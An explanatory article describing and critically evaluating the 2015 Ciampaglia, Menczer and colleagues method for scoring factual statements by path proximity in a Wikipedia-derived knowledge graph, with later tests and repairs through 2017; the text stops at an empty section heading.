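# Computational fact-checking from knowledge graphs: the 2015 study by Ciampaglia, Menczer and colleagues

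## How the 2015 method scores a statement

Computational fact-checking uses computer programs to judge factual claims, or to help people judge them. Some of these programs use a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are entities (people, places, organisations, ideas) and whose edges are factual relations between them. On 17 June 2015, six researchers published one such method in the journal PLOS ONE. It finds a simple statement's subject and object in a network of facts from Wikipedia, then scores the statement between 0 and 1 according to how close the two are in the network.

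*Computational Fact Checking from Knowledge Networks* (Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues, 2015) addresses the problem that expert journalists cannot keep up with the claims that appear online. In *Toward Computational Fact-Checking*, a talk given eight months before the paper was published, Ciampaglia (2014) had also raised the problem of money, since checking is manual work and only large organisations such as the New Yorker and Der Spiegel can afford departments for it. One of the talk's first slides came from a 2010 Pew report on the growing number of Americans who said that Barack Obama was a Muslim, a false claim that became the paper's main illustration.

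The study's six authors were, in order, Giovanni Luca Ciampaglia, Prashant Shiralkar, Luis Rocha, Johan Bollen, Filippo Menczer and Alessandro Flammini. All worked at Indiana University, and Rocha also had a post at the Gulbenkian institute in Portugal. According to their statement of contributions, all six designed the study, only Ciampaglia and Shiralkar ran the experiments and analysed the data, and everyone except Shiralkar wrote the text. Ciampaglia, then a postdoctoral fellow, said in Pacific Standard's *Fact-Checking With Wikipedia* that he joined the project "as the Wikipedia expert". Shiralkar completed a doctorate on the same subject under Menczer in 2017, according to *New PhD Graduate*, a notice from CNetS, the group's research centre at Indiana.

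### From infoboxes to a network

The method takes as input a triple, a statement made up of a subject, a predicate and an object, as in (Socrates, is a, person) or (Rome, is the capital of, Italy). A person or another program has to turn a sentence into a triple before the method can score it. In Route Fifty's *Fact verification as easy as spellcheck?* (2015), Ciampaglia counted this among the remaining obstacles, saying that a generally useful tool would have to be able to process text.

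Triples connect wherever they share an entity. (Rome, is the capital of, Italy) and (Italy, is a, country) share Italy, which becomes a node with one edge to Rome and another to country. Many triples connected this way form a knowledge graph. Ciampaglia and colleagues took theirs from DBpedia, a public database of structured facts that its maintainers extract from Wikipedia, chiefly from the summary boxes ("infoboxes") beside the articles. Obama's infobox, for example, had entries for Honolulu as his birthplace, Columbia University as one of three places of study, and the Democratic Party. The researchers left out the running text of the articles because they regarded the infoboxes as the least controversial part of Wikipedia and wanted a base of facts that human editors had vetted.

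The Wikipedia Knowledge Graph (WKG) combines three DBpedia datasets. "Types" contains triples that put an entity in a class, such as person. "Properties" contains the triples from the infoboxes. The DBpedia ontology, a catalogue of the classes, supplies "subClassOf" triples, which place one class inside another. Type triples dominate the source data. The slides from Ciampaglia's talk list 13.7 million of them in DBpedia, compared with 890,109 triples for team membership and 486,770 for place of birth.

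Ciampaglia and colleagues then dropped triples whose subject or object belonged to an outside vocabulary such as schema.org. They also dropped infobox triples whose object was a date or another measurement, such as (Aristotle, birthYear, 384 B.C.), reasoning that such values never occur as the subjects of other triples. That is a good reason in a network of one-way edges, where a path that entered "384 B.C." could never leave it. It is a weaker reason in the two-way network they finally used, where a path could connect two people through a shared birth year. Dropping these triples still helps there because it removes many accidental links. However, the method cannot check a birth date, a population or any other figure, because the graph has no node for it.

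The authors then discarded the predicates. They merged all triples with the same subject and object into a single edge, so "was born in" and "was mayor of" both became an unlabeled link between a person and a city. Finally, they ignored direction, so the edge from Rome to Italy also ran from Italy to Rome. They conceded that this destroys potentially useful information, but conjectured that the extra paths make up for the loss.

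The remaining network had about 3 million nodes and 23 million edges. It let Ciampaglia and colleagues treat fact-checking as a special case of link prediction, the task of guessing which missing edges of a network should exist. Here, that means distinguishing true statements that no infobox contains, which are missing edges that should exist, from false statements, which are edges that should not.

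### The formula

The score depends on one property of the nodes, their degree. An entity's degree, written k, is the number of statements in the WKG that include it. The authors use degree to measure how general an entity is. They give "United States" and "Male" as examples of very general entities. The enzyme terminal deoxynucleotidyl transferase is an example of a specific one.

Take a path that starts at the subject v₁, passes through the nodes v₂ to vₙ₋₁ and ends at the object vₙ. Its score is

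score of the path = 1 / (1 + log k(v₂) + log k(v₃) + … + log k(vₙ₋₁))

and the truth score of the statement is the score of its best path. If a direct edge joins subject and object, there are no nodes in between, the sum is empty and the score is 1. The authors call the result a "truth value", which invites misreading. It is not a probability. Nothing in the construction ensures that, of all statements with a score of 0.8, some 80% are true.

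The method penalises general nodes because they connect so many things that a path through one carries next to no information about any particular pair. Ciampaglia usually explained this with a bad argument about Obama. In the 2014 slides, the path from Obama to Lenin runs through "Man". In the version for Route Fifty, Obama is a person, and Stalin was a person and a communist, so Obama is connected to socialism. "Nobody would really buy this kind of argument," Ciampaglia said, because it passes through the concept of a human, and there are billions of humans.

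The logarithm can be interpreted in terms of probability. If a walker leaves each intermediate node by an edge picked at random, the chance of picking the edge that continues the path is 1/k at a node with k edges. These chances multiply over several nodes. Taking the logarithm of the product and reversing its sign gives the sum in the formula. The best path is the one the walker would be most likely to follow after the first step.

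Because the score falls as the sum rises, the best path is the one with the smallest sum. Finding it is a shortest-path problem like those route planners solve, except that the length of a path is the sum of log k for each node it passes through, rather than the miles of road. Since log k is never negative here, standard methods such as Dijkstra's algorithm can find the best path without trying every one. *Finding Streams in Knowledge Graphs to Support Fact Checking* (2017), a follow-up from the same group, calls the method Knowledge Linker and describes a short path as one with few entities, each of which has few connections to others.

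Some numbers make the trade-off concrete. The degrees in this table are invented for illustration.

| Path between subject and object | Score with natural logarithms | Score with logarithms to base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edge | 1 | 1 |
| One node of degree 10 | 0.303 | 0.500 |
| Two nodes of degree 10 | 0.178 | 0.333 |
| One node of degree 100 | 0.178 | 0.333 |
| One node of degree 1,000,000 | 0.067 | 0.143 |

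The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303, so a single node of degree 10 gives a score of 1/3.303, or 0.303. A second such node brings the sum of the logarithms to 4.605 and lowers the score to 0.178. One node of degree 100 gives the same score as the pair, since the logarithm of 100 is twice that of 10. A node of degree 1,000,000 gives the same score as six nodes of degree 10 in a row.

The paper's formula doesn't specify the base of its logarithm. As the last column shows, the choice of base affects the scores, but it doesn't affect how paths or statements rank, because changing the base multiplies every sum by the same positive constant. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores from the same graph. Under a rule such as "true if above 0.4", the statement in the table's second row would pass with one base and fail with the other.

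The sum includes only the degrees of the nodes between the subject and the object, not those of the subject and object themselves. A very well-connected object therefore tends to have an advantage, because it has many neighbours through which a path with a low sum can reach it.

### Barack Obama and Islam

For the statement "Barack Obama is a muslim", the algorithm looks for the path with the lowest total weight between the nodes for Obama and Islam. The path it found has seven steps, by Pacific Standard's count, and passes through the Association of American Universities and Canada. Ciampaglia and colleagues report a low score and attribute it to general nodes such as Canada.

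The path's length alone would have kept the score low. A path of seven steps has six intermediate nodes, and each must have at least two edges, one to arrive by and one to leave by. If all six had exactly two edges, the score would be 0.194 using natural logarithms, the maximum for a path of this length. A country with many edges lowers the score well below that maximum.

A much shorter path could link Obama to Islam. Obama is a person, and so is any Muslim politician with an entry for religion, so a path could run from Obama to the class of persons, then to the politician and then to Islam, in three steps. A program that only counted steps would prefer this path to the one through Canada. The penalty for passing through the "person" node must have been so high that the total for the six nodes on the longer path, including Canada, was lower.

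The authors also tried a rule that charges only for the most general node on the path. A direct edge again scores 1, and any other path scores

1 / (1 + the largest log k among its intermediate nodes).

With the table's invented degrees and natural logarithms, one node of degree 10 still gives 0.303, but two or even fifty such nodes now give 0.303 as well, whereas two gave 0.178 under the first rule. The single nodes of degree 100 and 1,000,000 keep their scores of 0.178 and 0.067. The length of the path no longer affects the score. To see the effect on the Obama path, suppose that Canada has an invented degree of 100,000 and the other five nodes have degree 10. The first rule gives 0.042 and the second gives 0.080, because the second counts only Canada and ignores the other five nodes. Under the second rule, a detour around Canada would also score higher, however long it was, if every node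 on it had a low enough degree. In their trials, Ciampaglia and colleagues got better results with the first rule on the graph with two-way edges, and they kept that combination.

Both rules come from the theory of distance closures, which Rocha had developed with Tiago Simas. An ordinary transitive closure adds an edge between any two nodes connected by a path. A distance closure does the same for networks whose edges have lengths, and gives each new edge a length. This is the sum of the lengths along the path in the "metric" closure, which the authors chose, and the largest of those lengths in the "ultra-metric" closure. The authors cite earlier work that Menczer co-wrote on social tagging and on predicting friendships online for the idea that the best path is the most informative one.

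The Path Ranking Algorithm, which Ni Lao, Tom Mitchell and William Cohen published in 2011, is closer in purpose to the 2015 method. It samples paths of limited length and learns from examples how to combine them into a prediction. The 2015 method uses one path and needs no training to produce a score. Ciampaglia and colleagues did not make this comparison in their preprint but added it for the journal version.

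### Connection and entailment

Ciampaglia, Menczer and colleagues describe their approach as "loosely inspired" by epistemic closure, a principle from the theory of knowledge. It holds, roughly, that someone who knows one thing, and knows that a second follows from it, is in a position to know the second too. The principle is useful for fact-checking because a program that could work out what follows from the facts in Wikipedia's infoboxes could confirm statements that no infobox contains.

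The comparison with epistemic closure is very loose, because closure requires entailment and a path through the WKG shows only that two things are connected. Some paths do trace a valid deduction. For example, (Socrates, is a, person) and (person, subClassOf, agent) entail that Socrates is an agent. But the formula penalises general nodes such as classes. If "person" has degree 1,000,000, this deduction scores 0.067, unless DBpedia already contains the conclusion as an edge.

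In an interview with Stevenson (2016) for *IU Researchers Create Tools to Track and Combat Fake News*, Ciampaglia gave the example of somebody who did not know that Barack and Michelle Obama were married but might infer it from a daughter they have in common. The guess is sensible but could be wrong, since people have children without marrying. Yet a daughter who appears in few infoboxes is a very specific node. If her degree is 10, the path through her scores 0.303, so the formula ranks the guess far above the deduction.

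The method also cannot count any fact as evidence against a statement. The infobox in Ciampaglia's slides lists Obama's religion as Christianity, which a human checker would treat as strong evidence that he is not a Muslim. In the WKG, an edge between Obama and Christianity is no evidence against an edge between Obama and Islam. At most, it adds another path between Obama and Islam. The authors acknowledge part of this limitation. Because the formula ignores what the predicate means, they restrict the method to the simplest predicates, such as "is a", and say that negation would need a more sophisticated definition of path length.

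Ciampaglia told Route Fifty that the algorithm "isn't really doing logic" and that it measures semantic relatedness. The method therefore assumes that the subject and object of a true statement are usually more closely connected, through specific entities, than those of a false one. No principle of epistemology guarantees this, so how often it holds has to be tested on statements whose truth is already known.

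## What the 2015 tests showed

Ciampaglia and colleagues tested the method on members of Congress, on simple facts such as capital cities, and on statements about people's education. They report most of the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of true statements with truth scores above a threshold against the share of false statements above it, for every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

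Suppose two true statements score 0.5 and 0.2, and three false ones score 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. It would still be 0.83 if every score were half as large, or if each false statement had a hundred copies. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing tests with different mixes of true and false statements, but it doesn't show how many false statements would pass a threshold when false statements are common.

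### Members of Congress

Before testing the method on facts, Ciampaglia, Menczer and colleagues compared four versions of it, each pairing one of the two scoring rules with either one-way or two-way edges. They tried to use each version to tell Democrats from Republicans in the 112th US Congress, which sat from 2011 to 2013. Their data covered 100 senators and 445 members of the House.

To predict each politician's party, Ciampaglia, Menczer and colleagues scored the statement "X endorses ideology Y" for every politician and each of the 819 nodes that DBpedia classes as ideologies, rather than scoring statements such as "this senator is a Democrat". They gave each politician's row of 819 scores to two standard classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new cases. K-nearest neighbours assigns a politician to the party most common among those with the most similar rows,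 and a random forest takes a vote among many decision trees. The researchers trained the classifiers on nine tenths of the politicians, used them to predict the party of the rest, and repeated this until they had predictions for every tenth. The table gives the AUROC for each version.

| | Nearest neighbours, one-way edges | Nearest neighbours, two-way edges | Random forest, one-way edges | Random forest, two-way edges |
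|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, charge for every node | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| House, charge for most general node | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Senate, charge for every node | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Senate, charge for most general node | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Penalizing every node worked clearly better. The evidence for two-way edges is much weaker. When every node was penalized, the random forest did equally well with either kind of edge, and nearest neighbours barely improved in the House. The only large gain, from 0.70 to 0.96, was for nearest neighbours in the Senate, which has only 100 members.

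Ciampaglia and colleagues also report that a random forest trained on the scores matched DW-NOMINATE, a scale that political scientists build from roll-call votes. The WKG contains no votes, but it may have contained each politician's party. A politician's infobox normally lists a party, as Obama's does, and a party's infobox normally lists its ideologies, so a path from a Republican senator to conservatism can run through the node for the Republican Party. The researchers describe deleting the edges under test in their later experiments, but not in this one. If the party edges stayed in the graph, the classifiers could have recovered each politician's party from paths through that party's node.

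When Ciampaglia and colleagues allowed only direct edges, the AUROC fell to 0.46 (random forest) and 0.54 (nearest neighbours) for the Senate, and to 0.66 and 0.54 for the House. They took this as confirmation that the signal comes from indirect connections. But this test counted only direct edges between a politician and an ideology, and politicians' infoboxes seldom name an ideology. Obama's lists a party and a religion but no ideology. Most rows were therefore probably almost blank. The direct edge from a politician to a party, by far the most useful one for this task, did not count because a party is not an ideology.

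The experiment shows that 819 scores taken together carry information about a politician's party. It did not test whether a high score for "this senator endorses conservatism" meant that the senator actually endorsed it. The classifiers also learned to interpret the scores from hundreds of labelled examples, whereas someone checking a single claim has one score and no training data.

### Capitals, couples and Oscar winners

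In the next test, the researchers judged each score on its own. They called it an "automatic game of trivia", according to Indiana University's press release, *Scientists create computational algorithm for fact-checking* (2015). They took 59 winners of the Oscar for best film and their directors, 17 US presidents and their spouses, 48 US states and their capitals, and 187 countries and their capitals. Within each group, they paired every subject with every object to form statements. For example, they paired Rome, as a capital, with Italy, India and the 185 other countries. The four groups produced 41,043 statements, of which 311 are true.

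A direct edge always scores 1, so a test that kept the true statements' own edges would only show that the program can look things up. Ciampaglia and colleagues therefore deleted those edges before scoring the statements, which is standard practice in link prediction. The deletion imitates the case the method is meant for, a true fact that no infobox lists. The imitation is imperfect because Rome and Italy, for example, have many other connections in Wikipedia, whereas the facts that editors leave out of infoboxes probably concern less well-documented things.

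Ciampaglia and colleagues deleted only the edges for true statements, so a false pair connected by another kind of edge still got a perfect score of 1. For example, if DBpedia lists Barbara Bush as a parent of George W. Bush, the statement that the two were married scores 1, because the WKG has no predicates to distinguish a parent from a spouse. In cases like this, the deletion makes the test harder than ordinary use.

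The table gives the results. Its last column is the number of false statements multiplied by the chance that a false statement outranks a true one.

| Subject area | True statements | False statements | AUROC | False statements above an average true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar-winning films and directors | 59 | 3,422 | 95% | about 170 |
| Presidential couples | 17 | 272 | 98% | about 5 |
| US state capitals | 48 | 2,256 | 100% | 11 at most |
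| World capitals | 187 | 34,782 | 95% | about 1,740 |

Ciampaglia and colleagues gave the figure for state capitals as 61% in both their preprint of January 2015 and the original paper. On 27 October, Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues (2015) changed it to 100% in *Correction* and replaced the graph of the four curves, without explaining what had gone wrong. The old figure was odd because it made the method little better than guessing on American states, while the method reached 95% on the whole world. The new figure is also consistent with a 2017 rerun in *Finding Streams in Knowledge Graphs to Support Fact Checking*, where the method reached 99% on another set of statements about state capitals.

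Even with a result of 95% for world capitals, an average true statement ranked below 5% of the 34,782 false ones, or about 1,740. If all 187 true statements ranked at that position, any threshold low enough to accept them would also accept those 1,740 false ones, and fewer than one in ten accepted statements would be true.

The errors could also be much less evenly spread. Suppose that nine true statements scored below every false one and the other 178 scored above every false one. The AUROC would again be 95%, yet a well-placed threshold would accept 178 true statements and no false ones. A fact-checker would find the method excellent in this case but nearly useless if the errors were more evenly spread. Even in this case, the fact-checker would need to know where to put the threshold, and Ciampaglia, Menczer and colleagues do not propose one. Without it, a person who got a score of 0.2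 for an unfamiliar claim could not tell whether to believe it.

The slides from Ciampaglia's 2014 talk list accuracies of 40%, 82%, 98% and 87% for the same four kinds of fact, also with direct edges deleted, but don't define accuracy. If it means how often the right answer ranked first, it is a much stricter measure than AUROC, and even 40% accuracy could accompany a high AUROC. It would also be closer to what people want in a trivia game, where they need the right answer to a question such as the capital of a given country.

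Another problem with these figures is that most of the false statements are very easy to reject. Rome, for example, has little to do with India. The same goes for the state capitals. The 2017 follow-up lists paths that a later method found between states and their capitals, such as one from Kansas to Topeka through the Kansas Department of Revenue. Paths like this are good evidence that Topeka is in Kansas. They distinguish Topeka from Sacramento, which was in the test, but not necessarily from other Kansas cities such as Wichita, which the test left out.

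The false claim "Wichita is the capital of Kansas" would have caused serious trouble for the method. DBpedia had 546,642 "isPartOf" triples, by the count in Ciampaglia's slides. If one of them put Wichita in Kansas, the claim would score 1. The true claim about Topeka could only tie that score with its own edge in place, and would lose with the edge deleted. The method could therefore have a perfect AUROC on state capitals and still fail on the mistake people are most likely to make, naming a state's largest city.

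### Statements rated by people

The study's hardest test used the Google Relation Extraction Corpus, which Google released to help researchers build programs that extract facts from text (Orr, 2013, *50,000 Lessons on How to Read*). Each entry has a triple and an excerpt from Wikipedia, and at least five people judged whether the triple held. One entry concerns whether Steve Tesich, the screenwriter of *Breaking Away*, graduated from Indiana University. Most raters said yes, but Tesich's infobox did not contain the fact.

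Ciampaglia and colleagues used 602 statements about academic degrees and 10,726 about institutions. They put the ratings on a scale from −5 (five noes) to +5 (five yeses). As before, they deleted the edge for any statement already in the graph. They kept only people with at least four statements in the WKG, because the method is unlikely to find several paths from a node with few edges. This filter is reasonable for a first experiment, but it excludes the people with the least information in Wikipedia's infoboxes, and the method would presumably do worse on them.

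The scores agreed only weakly with the ratings. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.17 for degrees and 0.09 for institutions. Squaring these values gives a rough estimate of how much variation the two rankings share, about 3% for degrees and less than 1% for institutions. Indiana University nevertheless announced in *Scientists create computational algorithm for fact-checking* that the system "consistently matched the assessment of human fact-checkers", which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.09.

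The reported p-values are 2 × 10⁻⁵ for degrees and 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ for institutions. A p-value is the chance of getting a correlation at least this strong if the scores and the ratings were unrelated. It depends on both sample size and the strength of the correlation, so even a trivial correlation has a tiny p-value in a large enough sample. The correlation for institutions is weaker but has a far smaller p-value, because there are almost 18 times as many statements about institutions as about degrees. In a sample of 602, a correlation of 0.09 would have a p-value of about 0.03. The p-values are good evidence that the correlations are not zero, but not that they are large enough to be useful.

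Ciampaglia and colleagues also plotted ROC curves for both relations and wrote that true statements got "consistently higher support" than false ones. The correlations allow a rough estimate of the difference. If the ratings are treated as yes or no and half of the statements are assumed to be true, the correlations correspond to an AUROC of about 0.60 for degrees and 0.55 for institutions. If nine in ten were true, the values would be about 0.66 and 0.59. Both sets of estimates are far below the results for capitals and couples. In the 2017 rerun, which used a newer graph and only statements on which the raters were unanimous, the method reached 0.62 for degrees and 0.88 for institutions.

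Some of the disagreement may come from the ratings. Orr describes the corpus's negative examples as cases where "the evidence does not support the relation", which doesn't mean the relation is false. An excerpt might mention a politician and a university without saying that the politician studied there, and raters would rightly answer no even if it were true. The meaning of "institution" is also unclear. Orr defines the relation as having attended or graduated from a place. Ciampaglia and colleagues write of "institutional affiliations" and give Albert Einstein and the Institute for Advanced Study as an example, but Einstein worked there and never studied there. A method that ignores predicates can't distinguish working at a place from studying there, and would give such a statement a high score whatever the raters thought.

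Ciampaglia and colleagues repeated the test with direct edges alone and got an AUROC of 0.47 for degrees and 0.52 for institutions. They concluded that the full method draws on indirect paths. Ciampaglia said in the press release that without such paths the program "performed poorly".

The baseline that used only direct edges could hardly have had an AUROC far from 0.5. It gives a statement a score of 1 if an edge joins its subject and object, and 0 otherwise. Few of the corpus's statements were in the WKG, and the researchers' procedure was to delete those that were. If they also did this for the baseline and missed none, every statement had the same score, every comparison was a tie, and the AUROC had to be exactly 0.5. The small departures from 0.5 suggest that they missed a few edges or ran the baseline before deleting any. Either way, so few statements had a direct edge that any method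 that picked up even a slight signal would have beaten the baseline.

A more informative baseline would also have used indirect paths, such as a program that counts the steps between subject and object and ignores degree. Ciampaglia and colleagues compared four versions on Congress, all of which penalise general nodes, and never tested the penalty against plain path length.

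## Reception, independent tests and repairs, 2015 to 2017

Some of the first press coverage repeated an exaggerated claim from Indiana University's press release, *Scientists create computational algorithm for fact-checking*. Route Fifty copied, almost word for word, the release's statement that the system "consistently matched" human fact-checkers. The paper's weak correlations don't support that statement, and further down the release mentions only "a positive correlation".

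CNetS lists ten items of coverage. One is the release itself, and three others, from Phys.org, Science Daily and ACM Tech News, carry its headline almost unchanged. The rest include Nature, the Wall Street Journal ("A New Way for Computers to Keep Our Facts Honest") and Wired UK ("Robot fact-checkers will soon be able to verify the web"). The PolitiFact article on the list, *Robots feeding fact checks?* (Selby, 2015), is about a different kind of tool, ClaimBuster, a University of Texas at Arlington project that picks out statements in presidential debates for journalists to check. Gizmodo wrote that the "only potential flaw" in the Indiana system was that its sources could be wrong.

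Ciampaglia was more careful in interviews. He told Pacific Standard that the method was like a grammar checker and that "the journalist is not a passive entity". He also admitted that the team didn't know why the method did badly on US state capitals, an anomaly that disappeared with the correction in October. A reporter asked him in Fusion's *Can we stop lies from spreading on the Internet?* whether the algorithm could recognise a statement that was technically true but misleading, and he said that it "cannot deal with those kinds of nuances". He explained that the US Department of Defense, which had paid for part of the work, wanted to understand how online misinformation might affect events on the ground.

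He told Route Fifty that the method might eventually help detect fraud or screen information during a disaster, but that a generally useful tool would not arrive "tomorrow or next summer". At a conference covered by Poynter (2016), he said he didn't believe any single tool could solve the whole problem of fact-checking.

Ciampaglia and colleagues wrote that fact-checking can be "effectively reduced to a simple network analysis problem". Later researchers, including some of the same authors, found that this reduction left out the predicate, which is essential.

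### One score for every predicate

Because the 2015 formula ignores the predicate, it gives the same truth score to every statement about the same pair of entities. "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu" and "Barack Obama has never been to Honolulu" both score 1, because his infobox links him to Honolulu. Swapping subject and object doesn't change the score either, so "Italy is the capital of Rome" scores the same as "Rome is the capital of Italy".

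Negation is the extreme case. If a tester took any set of statements and added the negation of each one, every pair would contain one true and one false statement with the same score. The AUROC would then be exactly 0.5, whatever the graph contained.

Science News' *People are bad at spotting fake news. Can computer programs do better?* (2018) reports that the system correctly rated it likely that George W. Bush was married to Laura Bush, but also rated it likely that he was married to Barbara Bush, his mother. The 2015 tests seldom exposed this kind of mistake because most of their false statements were easy.

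### Capitals and large cities

Shi and Weninger (2016), in *Discriminative Predicate Path Mining for Fact Checking in Knowledge Graphs*, gave the method a harder test. They paired each of the 50 US states with its five most populous cities, and also with its capital in the nine states where the capital was not among those five. This produced 259 statements, of which 50 were true. The false answers were now other cities in the same state, such as Chicago for Illinois. The 2015 method, which they call Semantic Proximity, had an AUROC of 0.706, against 0.920 for their own method. When they used 200 randomly mismatched capitals as the false answers instead, the figures were 0.978 and 0.999. This difference shows how much easy false answers can raise the 2015 method's score.

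Shi and Weninger's method learns which chains of predicates indicate that a city is a state's capital. It first replaces the entities in a statement with their types, so that (Chicago, capitalOf, Illinois) becomes a question about cities and states in general. The program then takes known correct and known incorrect city–state pairs, deletes every capitalOf edge from the graph, and searches for all paths up to a fixed length between the city and the state in each pair.

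For each path, the program records the predicates and their directions but not the entities in between. A path from Springfield through a state agency to Illinois is recorded as "is the headquarters of something that has jurisdiction over". The same description fits a path from Topeka to Kansas, so examples from one state can help with another.

The program then builds a table with a row for each pair and a column for each chain. Each cell holds the number of paths of that kind. It keeps the columns with the most information gain, a measure of how far knowing the count reduces uncertainty about whether the pair is right. Finally, logistic regression assigns each remaining chain a weight w and converts a pair's counts x into a score:

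score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here b is a constant that the program also learns. As an invented example, suppose b is −2 and only the headquarters chain counts, with a weight of 0.5. A city with six state agencies then scores 0.73, and a city with none scores 0.12.

The headquarters chain ranked first for state capitals. Another of the top five chains was "somebody died in this city and in this state", which must be true of almost every large city. To get a readable definition of a predicate, Shi and Weninger filter out chains that are also common among the wrong pairs. They keep these chains for scoring because the regression can use them to identify false statements.

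The drawback of this approach is that it needs examples for every predicate. If the graph already contains the predicate, the program can generate the examples by treating listed pairs as right and unlisted pairs as wrong. But this kind of fact-checker is meant to find facts that the graph doesn't list, so some of the "wrong" examples may well be right.

The next table gives the AUROC for all eight of Shi and Weninger's tests. The last two tests use a graph of statements that a program extracted from biomedical texts. The Katz measure, from 1953, adds up all the short paths between two nodes and gives less weight to longer ones. It does not use predicates or degree.

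| Test | 2015 method | Katz measure | Shi and Weninger |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals against large cities | 0.706 | 0.370 | 0.920 |
| State capitals, random mismatches | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.999 |
| Civil War battles and commanders | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.749 |
| US presidents and vice-presidents | 0.805 | 0.791 | 0.993 |
| Companies and chief executives | 0.614 | 0.600 | 0.747 |
| Bestsellers and authors | 0.641 | 0.623 | 0.664 |
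| Proteins and diseases | 0.871 | 0.763 | 0.941 |
| Genes and cell functions | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.928 |

The Katz column is nearly the plain-path baseline that the 2015 study lacked. The 2015 method and the Katz measure score within 0.02 of each other on six of the eight tests, but the gap is much larger on the large-city test. Only 17 state capitals are also their state's largest city, and a large city has many paths to its state, so a measure that adds up paths tends to choose the wrong city. The 2015 method uses only the best path, which may have helped it avoid this error as much as the penalty did. It also beat all eight of the other existing methods that Shi and Weninger tried on this test.

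SimRank, which treats two nodes as similar if their neighbours are similar, did better than Shi and Weninger's own method on two relations, scoring 0.824 on chief executives and 0.695 on bestsellers. Shi and Weninger suggest this is because the graph offers few alternative chains that define these relations.

### The Indiana group's repairs

Shiralkar, Flammini, Menczer and Ciampaglia conceded the objection in *Finding Streams in Knowledge Graphs to Support Fact Checking*, writing that the 2015 algorithm "fails to account for the semantics of the target predicate". They proposed two new methods that don't need labelled examples.

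Both methods depend on a measure of similarity between predicates. The researchers counted how often each of the 663 predicates in their graph shares an entity with each of the others. "Spouse" and "child", for instance, can share a person. A predicate's profile consists of its counts with its neighbours, the predicates it shares entities with. To keep the most common neighbours from dominating, the researchers multiplied the logarithm of one plus each count by log(663/m), where m is the number of predicates the neighbour shares entities with. A neighbour that shares entities with all 663 therefore has a weight of zero. The similarity u of two predicates is the cosine of the angle between their profiles, which is 1 for profiles with the same proportions and 0 for profiles with nothing in common.

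Relational Knowledge Linker still looks for a single best path, but it divides the charge for each node by the similarity between the claimed predicate and the edge leading to that node:

score of the path = 1 / (log k(v₂)/u₁ + … + log k(vₙ₋₁)/uₙ₋₂ + 1/uₙ₋₁)

Here u₁ is the similarity for the first edge on the path, u₂ for the second, and so on. If every similarity is 1, the formula is the same as the 2015 one, and a path through one node of degree 10 scores 0.303 with natural logarithms. The same path scores 0.242 if both edges have a similarity of 0.8, and 0.030 if both have a similarity of 0.1.

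A direct edge now scores u instead of 1. For the claim that George W. Bush is married to his mother, an edge labelled "parent" would give a score equal to the similarity of "parent" and "spouse". This is perhaps only a small improvement, because both predicates apply to people and probably have similar profiles. The measure treats predicates as similar if they occur in the same surroundings, even if their meanings are incompatible. It also cannot handle negation, since the graph has no predicate such as "is not married to".

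The other new method, Knowledge Stream, treats evidence as flowing from the subject to the object along several paths, like water through pipes. Each edge has a capacity of u/(1 + log k), where k is the degree of the node it leads to, and a penalty of log k for each unit of flow. The program sends as much flow as the network can carry, at the lowest possible total penalty. A path can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity edge allows, and paths that share an edge have to divide its capacity. To get the truth score, the program multiplies the flow along each path by the path's score under the 2015 formula, then adds up the results.

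If an object has degree 100, a path that reaches it through a node of degree 10, along edges with a similarity of 0.8, adds 0.043 to the truth score. A separate path through a node of degree 1,000, along edges with a similarity of 0.4, adds only 0.006. In one of the researchers' real examples, the program checks the claim that Malcolm Gladwell wrote *David and Goliath*. It sends more flow through *What the Dog Saw*, a Gladwell book that DBpedia links to *David and Goliath* in sequence, than through a third Gladwell book from the same publisher.

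The researchers compared the methods on eight datasets that they or others had constructed and six that they call real-world. Those six came from the Google corpus and a 2017 competition about people's professions and nationalities. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Method | Constructed datasets | Real-world datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Linker (the 2015 method) | 0.898 | 0.867 |
| Relational Knowledge Linker | 0.945 | 0.916 |
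| Knowledge Stream | 0.892 | 0.862 |
| Shi and Weninger's predicate paths | 0.968 | 0.854 |
| Katz measure | 0.887 | 0.905 |

Significance tests did not show that any method was clearly best overall. Relational Knowledge Linker is the most plausible example of a successful repair, but most of its advantage over the 2015 method comes from three datasets. It raised the AUROC from 0.636 to 0.863 on Civil War commanders, from 0.746 to 0.873 on vice-presidents and from 0.623 to 0.864 on academic degrees. On the other eleven datasets, the two methods' AUROCs differed by at most 0.06.

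Even the result for academic degrees is less impressive than it looks. The researchers also scored claims by multiplying the subject's number of edges by the object's, which reached 0.915, the best score of any method on that dataset. A program can evidently score well on it by favouring well-connected entities, such as common degrees, without finding any evidence about the person.

The comparison also omits Shi and Weninger's test with large cities, which had done the most to expose the problem. It does include their test with randomly mismatched capitals, on which the 2015 method already scored 0.994. It therefore remains unclear how well Relational Knowledge Linker would distinguish Topeka from Wichita.

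Knowledge Stream did slightly worse than the 2015 method on average, despite using more evidence. When the researchers varied the number of paths, they got the best average result with two. Limiting Knowledge Stream to two paths raised its average on the constructed datasets from 0.892 to 0.961 but lowered it on the real-world ones from 0.862 to 0.847. Because the researchers chose the number of paths using the same datasets, the improvement is probably somewhat overstated.

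Knowledge Stream was also slow, averaging 356 seconds per statement on a laptop. At that speed, the 41,043 statements in the 2015 trivia test would take about 169 days. Knowledge Stream's main attraction is that it shows a journalist several relevant facts, though these can be odd. One path supporting the statement that Ronald and Nancy Reagan were married runs from Ronald Reagan to his predecessor, P. Brown, then to Brown's wife, and then to her successor, Nancy Reagan.

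### Why the two papers disagree

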